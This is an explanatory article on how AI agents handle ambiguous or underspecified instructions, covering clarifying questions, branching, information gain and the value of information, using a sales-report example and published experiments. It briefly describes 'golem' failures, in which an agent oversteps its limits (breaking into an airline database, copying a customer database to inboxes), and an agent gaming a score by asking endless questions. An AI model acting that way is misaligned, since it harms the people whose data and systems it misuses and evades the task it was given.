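# Clarifying questions or complete specifications: how AI systems resolve ambiguous instructions

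## What an instruction leaves open

An instruction in ordinary language almost never settles everything an AI system must decide. The system can fill the gaps by asking clarifying questions, which ask the person who gave it the task what they want. The usual alternative is for that person to write a better instruction or, at the extreme, a complete specification, which is a document that fixes everything about the result before any work starts. Whether clarifying questions take less effort than a complete specification, or produce better results, depends a good deal on the kind of gaps the instruction leaves.

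The systems in question are language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. On its own, a language model produces only text. Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes how ordinary code around the model, called a harness, turns it into an agent by controlling its access to tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent then carries out a task over many steps, often without checking back before the end. A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and object, but an agent that misreads a task may already have acted on the mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone can correct it.

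Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Build a report of quarterly sales and send it to the team." A colleague of ten years would probably start without asking anything, but anyone newer would have questions. Quarters can follow the calendar or the company's fiscal year, and if the fiscal year starts in February, the first quarter ends in April and every figure in the report changes. "The team" could be the manager's five direct reports or the forty people in the sales department. The manager also hasn't specified whether the report should be a spreadsheet or slides, or whether refunds should be subtracted from the totals.

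### Ambiguous, underspecified or vague

A specification is everything a person has stated about what a result must be or do. It can be a hundred pages long, but here it is one sentence. An ambiguity is a wording with two or more distinct readings. "Quarterly" is ambiguous at any company whose fiscal quarters differ from the calendar's. Underspecification is missing information that the work needs, even if every stated word is clear. The report's format is underspecified but not ambiguous, because no word in the sentence has one meaning that favours slides and another that favours spreadsheets. Refunds are harder to classify. An accountant would say that "sales" has two readings, gross and net, while a manager who never uses those terms has left something out.

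Researchers define underspecification slightly differently. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, treats a request as ambiguous when each reading leads to a different but possibly complete answer, and as underspecified when nobody could solve it without the missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a software task as underspecified when the missing information would stop an expert from succeeding. That test is strict for the sales report, since an agent can finish a report in the wrong format. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition that fits better, in which a prompt omits an essential requirement and several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

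Philosophers of language use the word "ambiguous" more strictly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with three sisters who says they will visit one of them. The phrase "one of my sisters" has a single clear meaning but doesn't specify which sister. By that standard, "the team" is also unspecific rather than ambiguous. Everyday usage is looser, as the entry acknowledges, and AI research mostly follows it, so an instruction that could refer to either of two teams counts as having two readings. The entry also shows how much the setting can clarify what a speaker means. Someone who orders filet mignon and gets it raw will complain that this is not what they meant if they are in a restaurant, but not if they are at a butcher's counter.

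The distinction between ambiguity and underspecification has practical weight because an ambiguity sits in the text, where a careful reader can find it, while missing information may leave no trace at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested this directly. They took 48 agent tasks and wrote each in a full version and six damaged ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. One task happens to be a sales report. Its full version names the authoritative data source, its ambiguous version mentions only "available" sources, and a third version drops the guidance on sources altogether. Their grid, filled in for the manager's instruction (with "keep it internal" added, to give it a constraint), looks like this:

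| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fiscal or calendar quarters | The format of the report |
| Context | "The team" fits two mailing lists | Which sales database is the authoritative one |
| Constraint | Whether "internal" includes contractors | Whether customer names may appear |

Across 20,160 runs with five models and four harnesses, agents finished 77.0% of the fully specified tasks. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5%, but every finished run broke at least one constraint. This is partly because the scoring held agents to rules they hadn't been given. When the constraints were ambiguous, agents finished the task and followed the constraints in 33.7% of runs, so even badly worded rules gave them some guidance.

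Vagueness is a different problem. If the manager had asked for sales to "major customers", the threshold for "major" could be almost anywhere. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science models "tall" as "taller than t", with t left open. Unlike the Stanford entry, it counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity, but it notes that the possible readings of a vague word are close together (taller than 185 cm, taller than 186 cm), while the two meanings of "bat" are far apart. This affects how to phrase a clarifying question, because the manager can answer "Fiscal or calendar?" by picking one of two options, but answering "How major?" requires a number that the manager may not have.

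Two other problems come from the person rather than the wording. The manager may change their mind on Tuesday and want monthly figures, in which case Monday's instruction was accurate when they gave it. Or they may never have formed a wish about refunds. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, places this second failure before any words appear, because the speaker starts to express a meaning they have not yet settled on. An observer usually has to infer it from later behaviour, such as heavy revision or an inability to explain what the speaker originally meant. A rough test is to ask the manager whether refunds count. An immediate answer suggests that the instruction left out something the manager had already decided. If the manager had not considered the question, a longer specification from them would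 have left it open too.

Plenty of gaps do no harm. Abbaschian writes $M$ for the meaning the speaker intended and $\hat{M}$ for the meaning the listener reconstructed, and counts a misunderstanding only when

$$d(M, \hat{M}) \geq \tau,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two meanings and the threshold $\tau$ marks the point at which the listener would act or conclude differently. The choice of font falls below it for most managers. *LHAW* gets at the same thing by experiment: its authors run agents on each damaged task, compare the states in which the runs end, and sort the omissions into benign ones, ones that make outcomes diverge and ones that cause consistent failure.

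### Why more detail never completes a request

Adding detail does work, one gap at a time. *Specifications* (2024) describes a user who asked for a program to match the word "The" and got one that ignored capital letters; one extra sentence about case fixed it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) sets a formal standard for such repairs. The reworded input $c$ must determine a single answer $y_c$, so that

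$$p^{\star}(y_c \mid c) = 1,$$

and it must keep the meaning of the original. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" passes once it names the 1967 animated film. Swapping the snake for Mowgli would also yield a question with one answer, but to something the person never asked.

A trivia question can meet that standard, but the request for a sales report cannot, at least not with any rewording that a manager would have time to write, because each added phrase also needs interpretation. "Use fiscal quarters" leaves the dates unclear because the company moved its year-end two years ago. "Deduct refunds" leaves open whether a refund belongs to the quarter of the sale or the quarter when the money was returned.

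The classic example is a conversation in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, a 1986 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other says yes. The first looks, finds none and asks where it is. The other replies, "In the cells of the eggplant." The answer is true but useless to someone who wants a drink. Asking for "water to drink" would prevent this misunderstanding, but *purpose of meaning*, a chapter of an online book by Meaningness, describes situations in which that wording would be wrong. In a biochemistry laboratory, someone about to store a reagent that traces of moisture would ruin needs to know about the eggplant. A thirsty person might be happy with lemonade, which "water to drink" rules out. No one can list in advance all the circumstances that affect the right answer.

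O'Malley, in *Book Reviews*, noticed that Winograd and Flores never make clear whether stating all of one's assumptions is logically impossible or just hopeless in practice. For a manager with only an afternoon to write instructions, the practical difficulty is enough. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and a critic of the book, admitted in a short reply that some of its examples were a problem for existing methods. McCarthy (1986), in *Winograd's vagueness*, thought the remedy lay in formal treatments of context and in non-monotonic reasoning, which draws default conclusions and withdraws them when new facts arrive. On that view, a request can be incomplete as long as the listener has good defaults and is ready to drop them.

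Language models learn many defaults in training. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of task, left some out of each prompt, and found that models met 41.1% of the omitted requirements in at least 98% of outputs. Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply only in certain cases, such as how to treat refunds in a quarter with an unusual number of returns. Changing the prompt or the model version also affected these guesses more than it affected how models handled stated requirements. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as their number grew. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors probably handle longer lists, but people can still list only the requirements they think of.

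Schneier and Raghavan use the same refrigerator example and propose a measurement. Their "Genie coefficient" would score the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what it did, based on what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They distinguish a "Dionysus" failure, which follows the wording of a request but not its purpose, like buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee, from a "golem" failure, which delivers what the user wanted but does damage in the process, like booking a seat on a sold-out flight by breaking into the airline's database. An agent that emailed the team a single number per year, labelled "quarterly sales ÷ 4 available on request", would be committing a Dionysus failure. Copying the whole customer database to the team's inboxes to be sure nothing was missing would be closer to a golem failure. Reporting the second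 quarter's figures when the manager wanted the third's would be an ordinary mistake that fits neither category.

The coefficient is a proposal with no results yet, and it depends on human judges. It works best where reasonable people agree. No reasonable person wants the customer database, but two reasonable colleagues could easily disagree about whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters, and asking may then be the reasonable choice. Schneier and Raghavan allow for clarifying questions, but warn that a system could earn a perfect score by asking too many and never doing the job.

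### Four ways to close a gap

The manager can specify in advance by adding a paragraph about fiscal quarters, refunds and the mailing list. Once the instruction has gone out, the agent can ask for clarification, branch, or act on the reading it judges most likely. Branching means answering or building for each of several readings, for example by making one table of fiscal quarters and one of calendar quarters. *AQuA* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions about images, observes that people likewise infer the answer from context, give every answer when there are only a few, or ask a follow-up question, depending on how uncertain they are.

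Acting on the most likely reading and stating the assumption should be treated separately from doing so silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of research agents into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed a gap. An agent that writes "I have used fiscal quarters" at the top of the report gives the manager a chance to object, though this helps less if the report has already reached forty people. Conversational systems also hedge or refuse, according to earlier work cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), but neither response supplies the missing detail.

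Winograd and Flores would favour asking. In O'Malley's summary, they hold that language works without complete statements because breakdowns are rare and both parties are ready to enter a dialogue when one occurs. But asking can also go wrong. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared branching, which gives several interpretations in one reply, each with its own answer, with a procedure that put a question to a simulated user played by a language model. Branching did better, partly because some of the questions targeted the wrong point of uncertainty, which is a weakness of asking. Another part of the difference arose because the simulated user did not cover all the replies a person might give, so the result is weaker evidence about asking a human being. Branching also has drawbacks, and it suits some gaps better than others. It suits a choice between two tables, which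 can both go in one report, better than a choice between two teams to email, because an email cannot be unsent.

### What "more efficient" can mean

The claim that dialogue is more efficient than a complete specification can mean at least three things. It can mean that the person writes fewer words, since a one-line instruction and the reply "fiscal" are shorter than a page of requirements. It can mean less time from the instruction to a usable report. If the manager is in a meeting until four, that one-word reply may take three hours to arrive, and writing the page of requirements would have been quicker. Or it can mean a better result for the same effort.

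In experiments, agents that succeed more often do not always take fewer steps or use fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents shortened descriptions of software faults and let them question a simulated user who had the full version. Success rose by up to 74% over agents that could not ask. Asking did not reduce the number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, averaged 75 steps with questions and 65 without, while Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 either way. Lower token use can also accompany worse results. Huang and colleagues found that agents with a missing goal used about 7,200 fewer tokens than agents with an ambiguous one, but finished 13.8% of tasks, compared with 25.9%. Some of the agents with a missing goal had stopped to ask a question, which nobody answered under the rules of the experiment.

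## The twenty-questions argument

In the parlour game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other has up to twenty yes/no questions to work out what it is. A good question removes about half of the remaining possibilities whichever way the answer goes. Ten such questions reduce a thousand possibilities to one, and twenty reduce 1,048,576, or $2^{20}$, to one. The game suggests an argument for dialogue over complete specifications:

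1. What a person wants is one item in a hypothesis space, the set of things the person might want as the questioner represents it.
2. Each yes/no answer can halve that set.
3. Twenty answers can therefore pick out one item from more than a million.
4. Picking out one item from a million in writing would take a long document.
5. So a short dialogue can replace a long document.

The mathematics of halving is correct. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) proves that a player who may ask about any group of items can find one of $2^k$ items in exactly $k$ questions by always splitting the remaining items evenly, and that no other strategy has a better worst case. But the claim about the document is wrong, and the argument relies heavily on the assumption that the questioner already has the right set of possibilities.

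### Entropy and expected information gain

The standard measure of the uncertainty left at any point in the game is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If $\theta$ stands for what the person wants and $p(\theta)$ for the probability the questioner gives to each possibility, the entropy is

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta),$$

measured in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of three bits, which matches the three halving questions it takes to find one of them. A question's expected information gain is the average drop in entropy that its answer will bring:

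$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_{a} p(a \mid q)\,H(\theta \mid q, a).$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible answers, and $H(\theta \mid q, a)$ is the entropy left after hearing $a$. The formula averages over the answers because the questioner must choose the question before knowing the answer.

Suppose that three things are open in the manager's sales report: fiscal or calendar quarters, gross or net sales, and slides or a spreadsheet. That makes eight possible reports, and if all are equally likely the entropy is three bits. "Do you mean fiscal quarters?" leaves four reports after either answer. Four equally likely reports have an entropy of two bits, so the expected gain is

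$$3 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\right) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Asking "Do you want slides of net sales by fiscal quarter?" tests only one of the eight possible reports. The manager has a one-in-eight chance of saying yes, which would resolve the ambiguity completely. After a no, seven reports and 2.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the expected information gain is $3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\cdot 2.81$, or about 0.54 bits. The gain is also lower when one answer is much more likely than the other. If the agent is already 95% sure that the manager means fiscal quarters, it can expect to gain only 0.29 bits by asking about them.

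A yes/no question provides at most one bit of information, while a question with $n$ equally likely answers provides $\log_2 n$ bits. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* that the most informative question would list every possibility and ask the user to choose one, but the user would then have to examine the whole list. They settle for questions with few answers that split the possibilities evenly.

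So far, each possible wish has fixed the answer to every question. When it doesn't, a question can look informative merely because nobody knows the answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game about a famous man born in the twentieth century. It uses an equivalent form of the expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew who the man was. For "Is this person European?", the illustrative values are 0.97 and 0.17 bits, so the gain is 0.80. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But knowing that the man is Hugh Laurie would hardly help anyone answer that question, so 0.88 bits remain and the gain is 0.01.

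### A document needs the same number of bits

If a catalogue numbered all 1,048,576 possible reports, the manager could specify one by writing "No. 734,912". A number of at most seven digits would replace twenty questions and their answers. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely items takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, whether the person writes them down unprompted or gives them one answer at a time. Adapting each question to the previous answers doesn't reduce the number needed, since a fixed list of twenty questions, one for each binary digit of the catalogue number, works just as well.

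No such catalogue exists, and a manager could not find the right entry in one even given an afternoon. Dialogue saves the manager effort here, though it doesn't save any bits. A manager who reads "Gross or net?" doesn't need to have known beforehand that the distinction mattered, and only has to recognise the right option. The mathematics does not measure how much effort this saves.

Dialogue can also save questions if the choices depend on one another. Suppose the agent first needs to know whether the manager wants slides or a spreadsheet. For slides, the next question is whether to use charts or tables, while for a spreadsheet it is whether to include the formulas. If every answer leads to a different either-or question, a tree of choices five levels deep contains $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ questions, but in a dialogue the agent asks only the five along one path. A fixed questionnaire has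 to include all 31. A specification also has to cover all 31 if its writer can't yet tell which branch will apply, perhaps because that depends on what the sales database contains. But a manager who already knows the path can specify it in five sentences, and then dialogue saves no questions.

If a task involves ten independent choices, and the agent considers both options equally likely in each, the manager has to give ten answers, whether in a conversation or on a form. The form would probably be quicker, because the manager could fill it in at one sitting.

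Most real choices aren't coin tosses, since the agent has defaults. Suppose it has a default for each of the ten choices and each default is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The entropy of one choice is then

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

and ten of them come to about 4.7 bits instead of ten. The agent can list its defaults and ask whether they are all right. The answer will be yes with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and in those cases one question has done the work of ten. In the other 65% at least one default is wrong. If the agent asks "Which of these should I change?" instead, a single reply can settle everything, provided the manager reads all ten lines and notices the mistake.

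A manager who knew the agent's defaults could use them just as well in writing, by stating only the exceptions, of which there would be one on average. Dialogue has an advantage here because people seldom know what an agent will assume. The saving also shrinks quickly as the defaults get worse. At 70% accuracy, the entropy is 8.8 bits, and the chance that all ten defaults are right falls to about 3%. For requirements that apply only in certain cases, even 70% may be too high, since the models that Yang and colleagues tested missed most of them.

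### What the game takes for granted

Twenty independent yes/no choices are enough to produce about a million possibilities. A report with forty such choices has about a trillion possible forms, and identifying one of them takes forty answers. The large number in the argument comes from doubling, but more questions are needed as a real task gains requirements, because each requirement doubles the possibilities and each question only halves them.

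The questioner also needs to be halving the right set of possibilities. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small language model to play the game by rewarding it for questions that would narrow down a list of 100 varied animals. They trained a second copy with a list of 100 mammals, but still told it to guess an animal. For this copy the question "Is it a mammal?" earned no reward, because every item on its list was one. On new animals of all kinds, the first copy found the answer in 41.3% of games and the second in 16.7%. The second did worse even when the answer was a mammal. Because the mammal list also limited which animals came up in training, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a bad hypothesis space from that of narrow practice. The result fits what one would expect of an agent that considers eight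 kinds of sales report when the manager wants a ninth, and grows more certain of a wrong one with each answer.

Even when the right item is in the set, the questioner may misjudge how likely each item is. Choudhury and colleagues found that models put too much confidence in a handful of candidates and kept proposing ones that earlier answers had ruled out. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' experiments, choosing questions by the model's own probabilities worked worse than treating all its candidates as equally likely. Cui and colleagues assume an opponent who picks the hardest item. One of their examples has three items, and each available question singles out one of them. A player who always starts with the same question needs two questions for two of the items. A player who picks the first question at random needs $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2 = 1\tfrac{2}{3}$ on average, whatever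 the item. Managers aren't opponents, but planning for the hardest item also protects a manager with unusual wishes from an agent that plans for typical ones.

Then there is the assumption that every answer is true. The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam each asked what happens if the answerer may lie, and the Rényi–Ulam game takes its name from them. With one lie allowed, $q$ answers can go $q + 1$ ways for each item: no lie, or a lie in any one of the $q$ places. The questioner must be able to tell all these cases apart for different items, so finding one of $2^{20}$ items requires

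$$2^{20}(q+1) \leq 2^{q}.$$

The smallest $q$ that satisfies this is 25, and Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough. That is only five extra questions, but the questioner has to know in advance that there will be at most one lie. If each answer instead has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a questioner who halves the set twenty times without checking any answers ends up with the right item only 12% of the time. Each answer then provides at most 0.53 bits of information, so a reliable result takes about 38 questions or more.

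A manager who thinks "net" means "after tax" will give the agent a false answer in good faith. Cui and colleagues assume such answers don't occur. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but leave this out of their model for simplicity. Choudhury and colleagues allow for some error by discarding a candidate only when it would make one of the recorded answers very unlikely.

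An even split is also useless if nobody can answer the question that produces it. The proof in *Game of Thought* allows questions that join arbitrary items with "or", such as whether the report is number 3, 17 or 204. The easy solution no longer works once the player must choose from a limited set of sensible questions. Cui and colleagues show that even deciding whether $k$ of the available questions could isolate one particular item is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it.

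With a limited number of questions, always choosing the one with the largest immediate gain can also be a mistake. Kriz and colleagues built a puzzle with 32 diseases and 24 tests, only eight of which work in any given setting. One further test reveals the setting but gives no information about the disease, so a player who looks only one step ahead has no reason to choose it. A model trained to count the gain over two steps learned to start with this test, and after five tests the results identified the disease in 75.0% of cases, compared with 30.2% for a model trained on one step. That comparison rests on a single training run of each kind. Similarly, the answer to "Who is going to read this report?" may settle none of the ten choices but still help the agent decide which of them to ask about.

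The questions don't have to be yes/no questions, either. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify 858 everyday objects, with up to 50 questions for each object. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (2024) found 32.1% of the objects when it could ask only yes/no questions and 39.4% when it could ask anything. Even with a free choice, 94.1% of its questions were closed, often in long runs such as "Is it made in Ohio?" followed by the same question about New York. When it could ask only open questions, apart from the final guess, it found 97.4% of the objects and needed 8.3 questions on average. Repeatedly halving a known list of 858 objects takes about ten yes/no questions, and the model didn't have the list. "What is it made of?" brings more than one bit because the answerer has to describe the object instead of just saying yes or no, but a manager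 might not reply as fully as the model that answered in this experiment.

Finally, players of the game assume that the answer exists before the first question. The physicist John Wheeler used to describe a round in which his friends had secretly agreed not to choose a word. Each of them answered as they liked, as long as some object still fitted all the answers so far. Wheeler eventually guessed "cloud", and they told him he was right, although no one had been thinking of a cloud when he began. A manager who has never thought about refunds may likewise make up an answer when asked about them, choosing one that fits their earlier answers.

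### How well language models play

Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that models are better at proposing solutions than at choosing questions, so they used the models' proposals to help choose the questions. In their method, the model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far and writes five candidate questions. The model then answers each question for each animal on the list, and a program picks the question that splits the list most evenly. They tested this on 15 animals, with ten questions per game, and scored from 0 to 10 how high the right animal ranked among the model's ten guesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, averaged 4.9 when it chose its questions without the method and 6.2 with it. The newer GPT-4o mini went from 5.5 to 6.8, but it reached 6.6 when it only wrote five questions and picked one as the best.

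Choudhury and colleagues played the full twenty questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, and never showed the models the lists. Their method, BED-LLM, also has the model propose candidates and discards those that conflict with earlier answers, but it scores questions by the full expected information gain, including the uncertainty that thrash metal illustrates. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, the success rates were:

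| How the model chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoned in writing first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Took the most even split of its candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Fourteen questions would be enough to identify one animal among ten thousand if each question halved the remaining possibilities, so finding 45% of the animals after twenty questions is far from ideal. The model evidently had the knowledge it needed, since its score more than doubled when a program did the arithmetic. Part of the improvement came from having good candidate questions. GPT-4o found 70% of the animals when it saw the same candidate questions and chose among them by its own judgement.

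The arithmetic is slow because the model has to answer many imaginary questions before it asks a real one. Two groups have tried to do this work once, during training, so that the finished model asks good questions straight away. Statisticians call this amortising. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) rewarded two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for informative questions and correct guesses. On animals not seen in training, the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 7.6% to 21.0%. The 14-billion-parameter version improved less, from 35.0% to 39.2%. Both played 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. In this comparison, BED-LLM lowered the larger model's score on animals to 26.4%, so BED-LLM's benefits are less dependable than the original results suggest.

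Kriz and colleagues trained both the questions and the written reasoning that precedes each one. They based the reward on answers that OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 gave for a fixed list of 200 animals, and no longer on the small model's own beliefs. The trained model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, identified 43.3% of new animals within twenty questions. It also identified 40.7% of plants, which it had never practised on, but only 17.3% of celebrities.

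None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. The results for GPT-4o mini suggest that better models need less help, and a current model might come close to BED-LLM's scores without help. People did better than the models in a small comparison by Hutson and colleagues. Two of the researchers found the object in 96.3% of their games and two volunteers in 88.8%, while the models found it in 39.4% to 74.1% under the same rules.

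### From animals to requirements

Suppose the answer is an okapi. Once the model has guessed the word, it can describe the striped legs, the long tongue and the forests of Congo, though none of these came up in the game. The twenty answers only had to identify an animal that both players already knew about. A dialogue can replace a long document in the same way if the document already exists. For example, when the manager wants last year's report with this year's figures, the agent only has to find out which report that was. If nobody has made such a report before, the manager must supply each of its unusual features, in answers or in writing.

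Animals also have features that go together. "Is it a bird?" settles feathers, eggs and a beak at once, while the answer about fiscal quarters gives no information about refunds. In the game, all that matters is whether the final guess is right. Entropy also gives a bit about the font the same weight as a bit about the currency, so an agent that maximises information may ask questions whose answers make no important difference.

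The code experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues comes closer to real requirements. They took short programming tasks from two standard collections, HumanEval and the harder APPS, and let the model ask up to four questions about what the program should do. One task is to remove all elements that occur more than once from a list of numbers. Given 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, the program could return 4, 3, 5 or just 3. In the open version, the model gives an input like this and asks for the correct output. The selection method favours inputs on which the model's candidate programs disagree most. In the yes/no version, the model proposes both an input and an output and asks whether the pair is correct.

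Four short answers about what a program must do greatly improved GPT-4o mini's results on the APPS tasks. With no questions, its programs passed all the hidden tests about 36% of the time. One open question chosen by the selection method raised this to 68.0%, and four raised it to 87.2%, compared with 75.1% when the model chose four open questions unaided. With four yes/no questions, the pass rate was 75.3% with the selection method and 62.9% without it.

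Much of the improvement may have nothing to do with ambiguity, however. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that a model can fail a clear task because it is hard, and worked examples then help with the difficulty. Their procedure also discards programs that contradict the answers, which would raise the pass rate of any unreliable programmer. The answers came from running a correct solution, so the "user" could easily give the exact output for any input. Someone who wants a program written doesn't have a correct one to run and would have to work out each output by hand. The inputs that best separate the candidate programs also tend to be odd cases that person hadn't considered.

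The gains have been smaller where the target is less definite than an animal or a program. Choudhury and colleagues also had models learn the film tastes of 200 simulated users through five multiple-choice questions. BED-LLM led to better-rated recommendations than direct questioning, but by a much narrower margin than in the guessing games. Hartmann and colleagues tried their trained models on MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before it answers a medical question. Training on object guessing raised the smaller model's accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. Kriz and colleagues did better with MediQ by training on a guessing game about diseases. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions (four more correct cases out of 95) and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties (five more out of 92).

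MediQ, as Hartmann and colleagues used it, also tests whether a model knows when to stop asking, which the guessing game does not. A player who guesses "okapi" learns at once whether that is right, but an agent with a half-specified report gets no such feedback and has to decide for itself whether it has asked enough. The training had mixed effects on this. The smaller model committed to a wrong answer in 33.4% of cases, down from 36.1%, but the larger model's rate rose from 20.7% to 22.2%.

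## Which questions are worth asking

The answer to a clarifying question has value if it could change what the agent does, and the value depends on how much better the result would then be. For example, fiscal and calendar quarters are the same at a company whose fiscal year starts in January. An agent there may have no idea which kind a manager wants in a report, so asking "Fiscal or calendar?" would give it a full bit of information. But the report would be identical after either answer, so the question would waste the manager's time.

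### The value of an answer

Decision theorists measure this with the expected value of perfect information. Let $x$ stand for an action, such as sending a particular version of the report, and let $U(x, \theta)$ measure how good that action turns out to be if the person wants $\theta$. Then

$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\max_{x} U(x,\theta)\right] - \max_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[U(x,\theta)\right].$$

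The first term is the average result if the agent learns what the person wants before acting. The second is the best average result it can get by acting now. The difference is never negative, and it is the most any question can be worth, since a real answer usually reveals only part of what the person wants. The difference is zero when the same action is best in every case, as with the company with the January fiscal year.

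*The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard, who published it in 1966, and illustrates it with an umbrella. On a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, someone who goes out in a $500 suit without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50, so without a forecast it makes sense to buy a $20 umbrella. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy one only if rain was coming, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18.

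For an agent with one likely reading, the theory reduces to a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the most likely reading is right, $L$ the loss if the agent acts on it and it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of asking. Acting without asking loses $(1-p)L$ on average. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs $c$ and nothing more. The agent should therefore ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

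Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the manager means fiscal quarters, and a question takes two minutes of the manager's time. If the agent is only preparing a draft, the manager might need five minutes to notice a mistake and send the draft back. The expected loss is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ minutes, so the agent should go ahead. For this draft, asking makes sense only if the agent is less than 60% sure.

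But if an email with the wrong figures goes to the forty people in the sales department, and each spends three minutes reading it and the correction, the loss is 120 minutes, even if nobody has made a decision based on the mistake. The expected loss is now 12 minutes, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 98.3% sure of its reading. So it makes sense for the agent to write the draft on the likely reading, state that reading at the top, and ask for confirmation before sending it.

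The rule also shows how badly an agent can choose if it ranks questions by expected information gain. If the agent has no idea which of two fonts the manager prefers, asking yields one bit. But a wrong font takes perhaps half a minute to change, so the answer saves only 15 seconds on average. If the agent is 95% sure of the mailing list, asking yields only 0.29 bits. But with 120 minutes at stake, the answer saves six minutes on average, 24 times as much.

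Branching, like the umbrella, limits how much a question can be worth. Including both a fiscal and a calendar table might add five seconds to each person's reading time. For the manager's five direct reports, that totals less than half a minute, so it takes less time than asking a two-minute question. For forty readers, it totals more than three minutes, so asking is better.

The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. Suppose there are two readings and the manager's answer is right with probability $r$. Asking helps only if $r$ is greater than $p$, and the value of the answer falls to $(r-p)L$. An agent that is 90% sure of its reading gains nothing by asking a manager who gets accounting terms right 85% of the time, because that reading remains more likely whatever the manager replies.

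### How systems find useful questions

A real agent isn't given the probabilities and losses in the formula, so it has to estimate them. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) does this for requests for technical help. When someone on a forum asks how to configure a setting in the Ubuntu operating system, a good question is "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" The make of their wifi card is unlikely to matter, and asking whether they have one exact version is too narrow, because a "no" rules out only that version.

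Their system finds ten similar posts and borrows the questions that people asked there. One neural network estimates how likely each possible answer $a$ is, and another estimates how useful the post would be with that answer added. The system then ranks the questions by

$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,U(\text{post} + a).$$

This leaves out the second term of the general formula, the value of acting now. That term is the same for every question, so the system can rank questions without it but can't tell whether even the best one is worth asking. Experts who judged 500 posts preferred the system's choices to those of simpler models, but they seldom agreed on a single best question. Agreement between pairs of experts was 0.15 on the best question and 0.58 on which questions were acceptable, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

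Programming makes it easier to see whether an answer matters, because a computer can run two versions of a program and compare the results. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this to decide when to ask. It has a language model write several programs from the same request and runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs match, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model then works out how these programs differ and writes questions to settle which behavior the user wants. For a request to "sort a list", some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the model would ask which order to use.

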